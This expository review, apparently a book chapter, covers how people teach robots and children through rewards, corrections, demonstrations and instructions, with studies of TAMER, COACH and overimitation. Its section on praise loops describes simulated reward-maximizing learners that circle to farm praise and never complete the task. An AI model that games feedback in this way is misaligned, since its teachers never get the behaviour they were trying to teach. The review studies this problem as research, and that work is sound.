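People give feedback differently even when they have the same controls and the same goal. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people watched a robot play the card game Set and scored each of its attempts from 1 to 10. The player has to find three cards that are either all alike or all different in each of four features, such as color and shape. Everyone gave correct answers close to full marks, but they disagreed about how to score near misses. Nine people based partial credit only on how many cards belonged to the correct answer, seven only on how many features satisfied the rules, and 20 on both.

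Each person scored consistently, and a simple formula with those two ingredients explained an average of 84% of the variation in a person's scores. The researchers then used each person's formula to score millions of boards and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks were right between 3.2% and 100% of the time. Each board had eight cards and 56 possible choices, so guessing would be right 1.8% of the time. Some people who scored sensibly taught their network almost nothing. People who knew more about machine learning, or who had played Set before, did not do significantly better.

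Set is a game with one right answer, and a different learning method might have worked better with the weaker formulas. The result still undermines the idea that reliable teachers are always effective. Two hosts may agree entirely on when a helper should clear a plate but disagree about whether clearing it a minute too early is nearly right.

### Weak robots get fewer of the corrections they need

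In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot's competence affects how people correct it. Sixty people from a university community each supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 colored shapes into matching holes, and they could take hold of the arm and redirect it. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

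| | Weak robot (25% success) | Competent robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted the reverse, expecting people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone. They now suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. When the arm's movements did not disguise its goal, people stopped the competent robot with about 15% of its path left and the weak one with less than 5% left. The weak robot needed three times as many corrections, which could have tired people, but they missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what fatigue would produce.

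These rates affect how much a learner can conclude from silence. Over 64 attempts, the weak robot would fail 48 times and succeed 16 times. People would leave about 5.4 of the failures and 15.7 of the successes uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected acts would be failures. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the competent one, which is hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. If the rates are right, a beginner should be especially wary of treating silence as approval.

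Teachers respond to what a robot appears to be doing, whether or not it is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and movements made it look responsive. People still adapted to it by exaggerating their demonstrations and changing their timing. Experiments with scripted robots, such as the one with the colored shapes, can therefore show how people react to a robot's behavior, but not whether their corrections would have taught it anything.

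### Longer studies and real homes

Most of these studies lasted a single session, too short for a teacher to get bored or forget what they said last time. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, brought 40 students into a laboratory five times each to teach a robot the names of household objects. Their study shows how consistent untrained teachers are from one session to the next, though with names rather than norms. A quarter of the students used the same name for at least two different objects. Several used "Cup" for a green cup in the first session, a red cup in the second and a mug in the third. Across the group, students gave the red cup 14 different names.

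Half of the students had a robot that forgot what it had learned in earlier sessions. It found 52% of the objects they asked for in the first session and between 22% and 29% after that, while the other version stayed at about 54%. Students with the forgetful robot did not reteach misidentified objects significantly more often than students with the other version. Only those with programming experience clearly reacted to the forgetting. By the last session they were showing the robot about 11 images per object, compared with three from students without that experience, but this did not make their robots more accurate. Ayub and colleagues planned to repeat the study in a smart home with people less used to robots.

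Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, had primary school pupils teach a robot by evaluating what it did, although the purpose was to help the pupils learn.

Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* that most tests of whether non-experts can teach robots by demonstration took place in laboratories with a robotics expert in the room. They plan to invite professional and family carers of older adults to a research house at Georgia Tech. Over three visits, the carers will guide a pair of robot arms through household tasks, with automated advice in place of the expert. They will choose the tasks themselves on the last visit. A second group will skip the first visit, which provides training, so that the researchers can measure what the training adds.

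The paper describes this design and has no results yet. The results should show what untrained carers find difficult when no expert is there to help. They will show less about norms, because the carers will be demonstrating chores rather than objecting to bad manners, and because three visits to a research house are very different from months with a robot at home.

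## Whether a correction works as a reward or as a message

When the host says "good" because her helper waited for a guest to finish, the helper can treat the praise as a reward and try to get more of it, or treat it as a message that waiting was right and work out from that what the host wants. Similarly, "no" can be a small penalty to avoid or information about an act. Both readings usually lead to the same behavior at the next meal, but they lead to different behavior when the teacher stops responding or when the act is one step in a longer sequence.

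In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) describe a father who rewards his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. If she shares only to earn his praise, she will gradually stop once he is no longer around. If she takes him to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she learns nothing new about sharing from his absence and can carry on. She may later find that sharing wins her friends, or come to enjoy it for its own sake.

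A message can also cover acts the learner hasn't tried yet. In another of their examples, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair from which he could reach the counter and a shiny object, which she knows is a butcher's knife. If the toddler considers why she objected, he can work out that the counter and the knife are off limits too, because reaching them is part of the same plan as climbing the chair. Finding the scolding merely unpleasant would teach him to avoid the chair. He might also associate the counter with the scolding, but he could just as easily associate the refrigerator with it.

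### Two model learners

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) models the two readings as ways a teacher might expect a learner to use feedback. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) develops these models further. Feedback f ranges from −1 for the harshest punishment to +1 for the best reward.

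The reward learner gives each act a value:

Q(s, a) = f + γf′ + γ²f″ + …

Here f is the feedback for act a in situation s, and f′, f″ and so on are the feedback the learner can get afterwards by choosing the best acts. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. The learner picks the act with the highest value.

The message learner tries to infer π*, the policy the teacher has in mind. It starts with a probability for each policy the teacher might want and revises them after every response:

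P(π* | all responses) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(f | s, a, π*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and Π multiplies together one term for each response. In the 2019 version, the likelihood of feedback f is 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the act was the one the teacher wanted, and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it wasn't.

Suppose the helper thinks it equally likely that the host wants a plate cleared or left alone. It clears the plate and gets a mild scolding (f = −0.5). That response has a likelihood of 0.27 if clearing was right and 0.73 if it was wrong, so the probability that clearing was right falls from 0.5 to 0.27. A second scolding lowers it to 0.12. If the host says nothing, f is 0, both likelihoods are 0.5, and the helper's estimate doesn't change.

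The reward learner adds up all the feedback it expects to receive, and the message learner does not. If γ is 0, or if the task has a single act, the sum has only one term and the two learners behave alike. An experiment to distinguish them therefore needs a task with several steps.

### The praise loop

Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three garden of tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right by following the path, which runs up the left side and along the top. Flower beds fill the other four tiles.

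Imagine an owner who praises each correct step (+0.5), scolds each wrong one (−0.5) and gives the dog treats for entering the house (+1). The dog earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 by walking straight home. But it could also do this, starting from the second tile of the path:

| Step | What the dog does | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Follows the path | +0.5 |
| Right | Follows the path to the tile beside the house | +0.5 |
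| Down | Steps into the flower bed | −0.5 |
| Left | Leaves the flower bed and is back where it began | +0.5 |
| | Total for one lap | +1.0 |

One lap on the way home raises the total from 2.5 to 3.5. If nothing ends the lesson, a reward learner that gives enough weight to future rewards never goes inside. With γ = 0.9, going in from the tile beside the house is worth 1, while circling forever is worth about 2.1. With γ = 0.75, the discount factor Sophie used in the cake-baking game, circling is worth only about 0.54, so the reward learner goes in. The message learner goes in at any discount factor, because the owner has told it which step is right on every tile.

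Computer scientists call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The owner could punish harder, but the dog would still gain 0.5 per lap even with a response of −1 for entering the flower bed. Rewarding only the arrival, not the steps along the way, is an easier fix. But a learner that treats feedback as a message then gets less information, because the teacher no longer confirms which steps are correct.

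In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found the same problem in learners that gave a lot of weight to future feedback. They traced it to people's tendency to give more praise than blame, which Sophie's players also showed.

### How people taught the dog

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each responded to 24 single moves, one for every possible step in the garden. They used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-step loop up the path, down through the flower beds and back to the start. The average total was +1.20.

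Ho and colleagues also asked people whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of praise and punishment to nothing at all. They asked because people might have thought that a scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it, which would make the loop unprofitable. Thirty-five of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. By their own judgments, 36 people had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat.

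About 15 of the teachers marked each step as right or wrong, much as the message model predicts. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a reward learner could keep earning praise by walking back and forth. The researchers had not predicted that pattern. These teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or may have assumed that it could already tell path from garden. In the 2015 analysis, only one person's feedback looked like a scheme of incentives.

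A shock is a more obvious incentive than a scolding, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people and two scales. One scale offered only physical treatment (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and the other only words. 36 of 40 people gave responses that contained loops on the physical scale, and 35 of 40 did on the verbal one.

In the next experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved steadily, then walked the six-step loop on the last day. It earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a net gain. Another 41 people saw the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. Their average was +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps had become weaker but still averaged about 0.43, so shorter loops may still have earned a net reward.

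In each of the last three experiments, 180 people taught learners that actually responded to feedback. Some taught versions of the reward learner and others taught versions of the message learner. In one experiment the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had mud on his shoes and had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet, a rule close to a household norm. The teachers could only scold, praise or do nothing.

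In all three experiments, people taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only the message learners reliably learned to reach the goal. The reward learners circled to collect praise. Their teachers watched this for up to ten simulated days and believed that a bonus depended on the learner's final performance. Even so, they reduced their praise for intermediate steps no more than the other teachers did. When the learner was a dog that sometimes moved at random, teachers gave slightly more praise to the reward learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

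Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Another possible explanation is that people intend their feedback as an incentive but are bad at designing incentives. Ho and colleagues note that even researchers who understand reinforcement learning create praise loops by accident. However, a teacher who had incentives in mind would probably notice a dog circling for treats and stop rewarding it, and these teachers had plenty of chances to do so. The experiments most strongly support a practical conclusion, that a machine that maximizes praise will often fail to learn what an ordinary person is trying to teach it, whether that person intends the praise as an incentive or as a message.

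### How TAMER and COACH use the same "good"

One way to avoid the loop is to stop adding up. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an algorithm called TAMER that learns to predict how much a person will reward each act and then chooses the act with the highest prediction. It ignores all later feedback, on the reasoning that the teacher has already considered the consequences of an act before praising it. In its simplest form, the update is

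Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

where Ĥ is the predicted feedback, h is the actual feedback and α sets the size of the change. This is the rule Sophie used, without the term for the future. TAMER makes no update when the teacher is silent, since the teacher may have stopped paying attention. When acts follow one another too quickly for a person to judge separately, it spreads the credit over the last fraction of a second.

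Nine people taught TAMER to play Tetris and 19 taught it to drive a simulated car out of a valley. At least a quarter of the people in each group could not program. By its third game of Tetris, TAMER was clearing about 66 lines per game, when most algorithms that learn without a teacher had barely begun to improve. The best of those algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. In the driving task, the four teachers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

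TAMER assumes that an act deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone already suspected that people raise their standards as a learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, some participants saw the dog run straight across the green tiles, some saw it take a safe detour, and some saw it take the best route. In the third round, everyone saw the dog take the detour and scored its steps from −50 to +50.

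| What the dog had done before | Average feedback for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | +9.8 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 |

People praised a step when it was an improvement and scolded the same step when it wasn't. The paper does not give the number of participants.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a second algorithm, COACH, for teachers like these. It assumes that feedback reflects an act's advantage:

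A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the act by the teacher's standard, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. The act's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the host values snatching a plate at 0, asking first at 6 and waiting at 10. If the helper nearly always snatches, asking has an advantage of about +6 and earns praise. Once the helper nearly always waits, asking has an advantage of about −4 and earns a complaint. The advantage of waiting shrinks toward zero as it becomes a habit, which would explain why teachers praise less over time.

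COACH has no table of predicted rewards. It changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The numbers θ determine the policy, and ∇ log π is the change in θ that would make the act more likely. As with the scores in the grid of colored cells, any praise makes the act more likely and any blame makes it less likely.

The two algorithms can respond to the same "good" in opposite ways. Suppose the host has praised waiting so enthusiastically that TAMER predicts a reward of 2.0 for it. TAMER also predicts 1.8 for clearing, carried over from praise for clearing finished plates. The helper waits and the host says "good" once, which counts as 1. With α = 0.5, the prediction for waiting falls to 2.0 + 0.5 × (1 − 2.0) = 1.5, which is below the 1.8 for clearing, so next time the helper clears the plate. If a COACH helper waits with probability 0.6 and otherwise clears, the same "good"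 raises its probability of waiting to about 0.69, given the same α and one adjustable number per act.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used many quick rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for that, it drove forward. In their other tests, COACH learned five behaviors in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned three. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used methods that suit COACH, so this is weak evidence about untrained teachers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

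People's feedback also only partly fits COACH's assumption. A dog that has always taken the detour gains no advantage by taking it again, so the feedback should be around zero, but people gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog with the best route as well as with its own past. Similarly, praise for a fully trained dog in the garden experiments weakened but did not disappear.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when the teacher doesn't give feedback in the way COACH expects. They showed that COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount. They also proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges when the teacher consistently scores each act by its immediate reward, by whether it is right (1) or wrong (0), or by its advantage.

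E-COACH achieves this by again adding up later feedback, and on average it makes the same updates as a standard reward-maximizing algorithm. That could bring back the praise loop. The proof for right-or-wrong scores assumes that a learner can keep earning 1 for correct acts forever. If the scores stop when the dog enters the house, the dog would earn more by circling than by going in, because three of the four steps in each lap are correct. A teacher who scored acts by their advantage would not create this problem, since a dog that keeps to its habits would earn zero on average.

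### Punishment that costs nothing

*Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments on how people expect punishment to work. People expected punishments that carried a message but imposed no loss on the offender to be as effective as those that did impose a loss, and in some situations they preferred them. If punishment worked only by imposing a loss, the message-only kind should be useless. People also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected an offender to learn more when its meaning was easier to work out.

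All four findings concern what people expect, so they do not show that offenders behave better after a costless punishment than after a fine. They fit with other research that Ho and colleagues cite, in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why.

The message in a correction also depends on what the teacher knows about the learner. According to studies that Ho and colleagues describe, people take praise as a good sign when the teacher doesn't know their ability, but as a bad sign when the teacher does, perhaps because it suggests the teacher expected little of them. Criticism has the opposite effect. A learner that treated praise only as a reward would respond the same way in both cases.

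### Where incentives explain more

A message can change behavior only if the learner learns something new from it. A six-year-old who knows that she mustn't take her brother's toys learns little about the rule from the tenth scolding. If the scolding still stops her, she is probably avoiding something unpleasant. So, probably, is a child who behaves well only while a parent is watching, which is how Ho and colleagues say a reward learner would behave.

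Incentives also help explain what children learn from parents who give in. The American mothers described earlier sometimes gave in over mess and inconvenience. As a message, giving in suggests that the rule is negotiable. It also rewards the child for protesting, so the child learns that protesting works, which the mother doesn't mean to say.

Simple punishment can even be a good way to teach about a danger that is usually absent. Ho and colleagues imagine a hive whose bees sting painfully but are rarely there. A learner who visits a few times without being stung may conclude that the hive is safe. If a teacher scolds the learner mildly on every visit, the learner receives a steady penalty close to the average harm, so it learns to stay away sooner than it would from stings alone. This works even if the learner doesn't know why the teacher is scolding. Trainers use the same principle to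 teach a pigeon to peck a button, feeding it first for approaching the button, then for touching it and finally for pecking it.

Machines have also had some success with feedback as reward. MacGlashan and colleagues mention a prosthetic arm whose controller learned this way, as well as Cobot, which had trouble when its users stopped rewarding it. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a teacher who used incentives carefully could teach every learner they tried, including the message learners. This teacher scolded steps into the garden or backward along the path and saved a large reward for the house. A teacher who signaled right and wrong succeeded mainly with the message learners. A person who doesn't know how a machine learns would therefore be safer using well-designed incentives, but the people in the experiments did not design such incentives.

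A correction can also work as both a reward and a message. A child can take candy as a sign that she did the right thing partly because she likes candy, which would make it a strange way to tell her that she did something wrong. Brain-imaging studies have found that praise and friendly faces activate some of the same areas as money or food, which suggests that approval is rewarding in itself. The effect of a reward still depends on how the child interprets it. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people lost interest in an activity when they felt that a reward was meant to control them, but became more interested when they took it as a sign that they were doing well.

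All of these experiments tested teachers, with virtual dogs and virtual children as the learners. They don't show whether real children take praise as a message, and Ho and colleagues ask whether parents create praise loops that their children learn to exploit.

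## Learning by copying, by being told and by being corrected

Correction is only one of the ways a newcomer learns how to behave. The helper at the dinner could watch an experienced waiter, or the host could explain the rules before the guests arrive. Watching shows the helper when one competent person clears plates, but not what would have happened if the waiter had cleared one sooner, or whether he reached from the guest's right because of a rule or out of habit. An explanation such as "clear when people have finished" names the right act, but it covers only the cases the host thinks of. She may not think of a guest who leaves half a steak on the plate to take a phone call. A correction can settle that case if the helper reaches for the plate and somebody sees it.

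### Copying more than necessary

A child who can't tell which details matter can copy all of them, and children often do. Overimitation is psychologists' term for copying steps that visibly do nothing to achieve the goal. *'Over-imitation'*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies, beginning with one that Horner and Whiten published in 2005. In that study, an adult showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a treat out of a box, with some useless steps included. Both species often copied everything when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees dropped the useless steps but the children kept them.

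One explanation is that children wrongly believe the extra steps work. In one experiment, an adult performed useless actions on a second container next to the one with the reward. Five-year-olds copied these actions only if a bridge connected the two containers. They were alone, and the experimenter had told them not to do anything "silly and extra." But mistaken beliefs can't explain why children in other studies copied steps that came after the adult had taken out the reward. The explanation also fits poorly with the results of *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014), a study of 94 children aged five to eight. The objects were simple and familiar, so the older children should have been the least confused, yet they copied more useless actions than the younger ones. According to Hoehl and colleagues' review, the children who copied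 an action were also more likely to call it silly afterwards.

The other main explanation is that children see the extra steps as a norm, part of how the thing is done. They copy more faithfully when an adult presents the sequence as a convention than when the goal seems to be the result, and they copied a useless step less when it meant the experimenter lost something valuable. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that social motives and beliefs about causes both play a part, and that the balance depends on the situation, including whether an adult stays to watch.

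*Social Learning in the Real-World* found overimitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, so people don't grow out of it, and it isn't just an attempt to please experimenters. This kind of copying suits conventions like where a fork belongs, which nobody can work out from first principles. Children also leave out steps that look accidental, which filters out some of the noise, but they are less selective about whom they copy. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied antisocial and prosocial models equally unless they knew more than one way to do the task, in which case they preferred the prosocial ones.

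How precisely children copy is less certain than the number of studies suggests. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, point out that many researchers record only whether a child performed an action. A child who taps a box once gets the same score as one who taps it five times, and researchers often ignore the order of the steps. In a prayer or a formal greeting, the norm may be the number and order of the actions. Most of the tasks also end with a reward, so some children may be copying to get it rather than because they think the actions are the proper way to behave.

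### Protesting when a puppet does it differently

A child who copies an adult may only want to stay out of trouble. Jensen and colleagues note that she gives better evidence of caring about a norm when she enforces it on someone else with nothing to gain. Researchers therefore have a child watch an adult use an object one way and then a puppet use it differently. Three-year-olds, and in one study 18-month-olds, often intervene by moving the object to where the adult put it or saying things like "Must go in there!" Children also criticize puppets for skipping useless steps, sometimes even after the puppet has reached its goal.

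Researchers classify what the child says to try to tell whether the child grasps the norm or is merely annoyed. In *How to Dax?*, "No, not in that way" counted as imperative protest, and "That is incorrect" as normative protest. Counting protests still misses some children who disapprove. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, 46 children aged three to six saw an adult do something wrong. Sixteen protested and 30 said nothing, but 17 of the silent children looked uneasy or angry.

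The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) doubts that the youngest protesters understand rules at all, and argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that learned associations could produce the same behavior. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and find surprises unpleasant. The child has just seen the adult's action, so the puppet's different action is a surprise. Adults have also often rewarded her for copying them, and she may feel that she is about to miss out on that reward. She says "No!" or "must" because she has learned that these words change what others do. Heyes adds that the children had very little reason to infer a rule, since they saw one person do something once, with no sign that anyone else did it or approved of it.

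Heyes proposes two changes to the experiment that would distinguish the explanations.

| Change to the experiment | If protest comes from learned associations | If protest comes from grasping a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Make the puppet's action as familiar to the child as the adult's | Children protest less | Little changes |
| First reward the child for doing the opposite of what an adult does | Children protest when the puppet copies the adult | Little changes |

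Nobody had run these tests when Heyes wrote, so Heyes cites a study of preschoolers who watched an adult tear a page out of a library book. Children who had protested showed a different early brain response, one linked to perception and attention, than those who had not when they later looked at pictures of people causing harm. That result is compatible with the association account, but it provides little evidence about what the children understood.

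Some findings in Hoehl and colleagues' review are harder for Heyes to explain. Children protest more when an adult has presented an action as a convention, for instance by giving the activity a name, than as a way to get a result. If the actions were equally familiar in both cases, surprise can't explain the difference. Heyes could answer that children have learned which phrases tend to come before disapproval, and the second test in the table would help settle whether they have.

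Whatever the reason for the protest, the puppet is being corrected by an untrained teacher, a three-year-old who may be enforcing something an adult did only once and for no particular reason. A robot or a younger sibling that learned from her would have no way of knowing that.

### What a group does and how it reacts

Children often see how a group behaves and how it reacts to others at the same time. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014) tested which of the two guides them. In a video, four adults took turns opening a box in a roundabout way that took, on average, 3.6 times as long as the method a fifth adult then used. Depending on the condition, the four responded to her with smiles and a thumbs-up, responded with frowns and "No, that's not how you do it!", or did not react. Forty-four three-year-olds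 then tried three such boxes themselves.

| What the child saw | Boxes, out of three, on which the child first tried the group's method |
|---|---|
| The group approved of the fifth adult | 2.91 |
| The group disapproved | 2.81 |
| The group did not react | 2.45 |
| No reaction, and both methods shown three times | 2.18 |

The children followed the group's behavior whether the group frowned or smiled at the alternative. With 11 children in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect of the reactions. It also didn't test what children do when a group disapproves of its own conduct, as when people litter and think littering is wrong. When the four adults frowned, their behavior and their disapproval both favored the slow method. Their behavior and reactions favored different methods only when they praised a method they hadn't used, and even then they never suggested that their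 own was wrong.

The adults in the video were also reacting to each other, not to the child. Turner and colleagues say that reactions aimed at the child, or coming from her parents, might influence her more. Most everyday corrections are of this kind, so the result doesn't mean children ignore them.

Children who follow the majority may also come to think that the majority is right. Heyes describes a study in which researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a certain kind of music was common in a group. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases like "that's not allowed." Adults make similar mistakes. Objections to common behavior are especially useful to a learner that treats everything common as required.

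### What telling can and cannot convey

Language can state a complicated rule that would take many examples to show. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired adults in an online game where learners had to collect valuable shapes and avoid those with negative value. Only the teacher could see which were which. Some teachers sent messages between rounds, and others replayed the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learners said what each of the eight possible shapes was worth.

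Both methods worked when the value depended on a single feature, such as color. When it depended on a combination, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", learners who had received messages did much better. Those who had only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although this effect was weak.

In a second experiment, the researchers hid the colors and shapes from some of the teachers, who could still see where the valuable objects were. Those who taught by writing messages had to use phrases like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Demonstrations worked as well as before, because most teachers played as well as they could. Similarly, a host who senses that it is too early to clear, but can't say what gives it away, can show the helper good timing more easily than she can explain it.

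The wording of an instruction also affects whether children follow it. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party and then heard someone recommend others. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described what people always do than when the speaker stated a personal preference. This was true whether the speaker was an adult or a child. But even when they heard the norm, children conformed only 28% of the time.

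### Showing and doing

People do a task differently when they want someone else to learn from it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models this in three steps. Let R be the demonstrator's goal and j the sequence of acts the learner sees.

1. P_doing(j | R) is the probability that someone who wants R, and is not thinking about an audience, does j.
2. P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R) is how strongly an observer would then believe that the person wants R.
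3. P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α is the probability that someone who is deliberately teaching does j. The larger α is, the more the teacher favors the clearest demonstration.

Suppose the host wants to show her helper that dirty plates go to the sink, ahead of her on the left, and not to the sideboard, ahead on the right. She can walk forward and then left, or left and then forward. The routes are equally long, so if she is just clearing up, she takes each 45% of the time and ends up at the sideboard by mistake the other 10%. Someone heading for the sideboard would reach the sink by mistake 8% of the time by going forward first and 2% of the time by going left first.

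Suppose the helper at first thinks both destinations are equally likely. If it sees the host go forward and then left, it becomes 85% sure that plates belong in the sink (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.08)). If it sees her go left first, it becomes 96% sure (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.02)). When the host is teaching and α is 10, she goes left first about 77% of the time.

Ho and colleagues tested this with 59 adults on a grid with three possible goals. Half were only trying to reach the goal. The other half knew that a partner who didn't know the goal would watch their moves. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people with a partner took the route that better revealed their goal in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people without one. They did this even though anyone watching could see which goal they reached in the end.

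The second experiment, with 58 people, was closer to teaching a norm. Participants crossed a floor of white and colored tiles. White tiles were always safe, and each of the three other colors was either safe or dangerous, meaning that participants lost points for stepping on it. People who were only crossing took the efficient route, so an observer couldn't tell whether they avoided purple tiles because purple was dangerous or because those tiles were out of the way. People who were showing which colors were safe made detours over the safe colors and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others, but they earned about as many points.

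Detours and repetitions in a demonstration help a learner who recognizes them as signals. In a paper on communicative demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that it depends on a shared understanding that the demonstrator means to convey something. A learner without that understanding might conclude that walking in circles is part of the task.

### Why teaching can stop children from exploring

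Children draw stronger conclusions from a demonstration when they think someone is teaching them. They take eye contact, pointing and phrases like "Watch this!" as signs that the adult has chosen what to show. Hoehl and colleagues' review describes five-year-olds who learned a needlessly long routine from an adult who addressed them. They kept using it after watching a silent stranger do the task efficiently, but dropped the extra steps if the stranger addressed them too.

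A child who believes that a teacher is helpful and knows the subject can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, describe this with a pair of equations much like those for showing. The learner updates her belief in a hypothesis h after seeing demonstration d:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P_learner(h)

She assumes that the teacher picks demonstrations that will make her believe the truth:

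P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

If a toy did four things, a helpful teacher would show all four. So when a teacher shows one and stops, the child has reason to think the toy does only one thing.

To test this, the researchers gave 85 preschoolers a toy that squeaked, lit up, played notes and hid a mirror. In the taught group, an adult said "This is how my toy works!" and made it squeak. In a second group, she did the same, then broke off because she had forgotten something. In a third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration.

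| | Taught | Interrupted | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action the child tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Share of playtime spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | n/a |

The taught children explored least, although the adult had encouraged every child to figure out how the toy worked. Children explored more when the lesson was interrupted because they could no longer assume that the adult had shown them everything. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing one teach another adult. Another child probably knows about as little as they do, so a lesson that is complete for that child should be complete for them.

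A host who carefully explains three rules for clearing the table may likewise lead her helper to assume that there isn't a fourth. Discovering an unmentioned rule is less pleasant than discovering an unmentioned function of a toy, but the learner makes the same inference in both cases. The more thorough the lesson, the more readily the learner takes an omission as evidence that there is nothing more to learn.

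Comments that come after a child has acted may not limit exploration in this way. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, gave a similar toy to 148 preschoolers. Some watched an adult demonstrate one of its functions and say "This is how this toy can be played with!" Others found a function by themselves before the adult said the same thing. The children who had watched then tried 4.4 kinds of action on average. Those who had found the function themselves tried 5.8, not far from the 6.1 or 6.2 in the groups that heard no such comment. Both groups that heard the comment spent just over half of their playtime on the function, so the late comment drew their attention to it just as well.

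The groups didn't differ reliably in how many other functions they found. The researchers replaced ten children in the two discovery groups who couldn't or wouldn't find a function by themselves, which may have left more adventurous children in those groups. The late comment was also praise, and an objection with the same timing could still discourage a child from exploring if she found it unpleasant.

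### Corrections for robots that learn from demonstrations

A robot can copy the movements in a demonstration, or it can work out which reward function would explain them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the demonstrator is just doing the task. Ho and colleagues gave one of these algorithms the paths from their tile experiment, and it still learned the true values of the colors better from people who were showing how to do the task than from people who were just doing it. If this result carries over from a small grid to real tasks, simply telling people that a robot is learning from them may help it learn.

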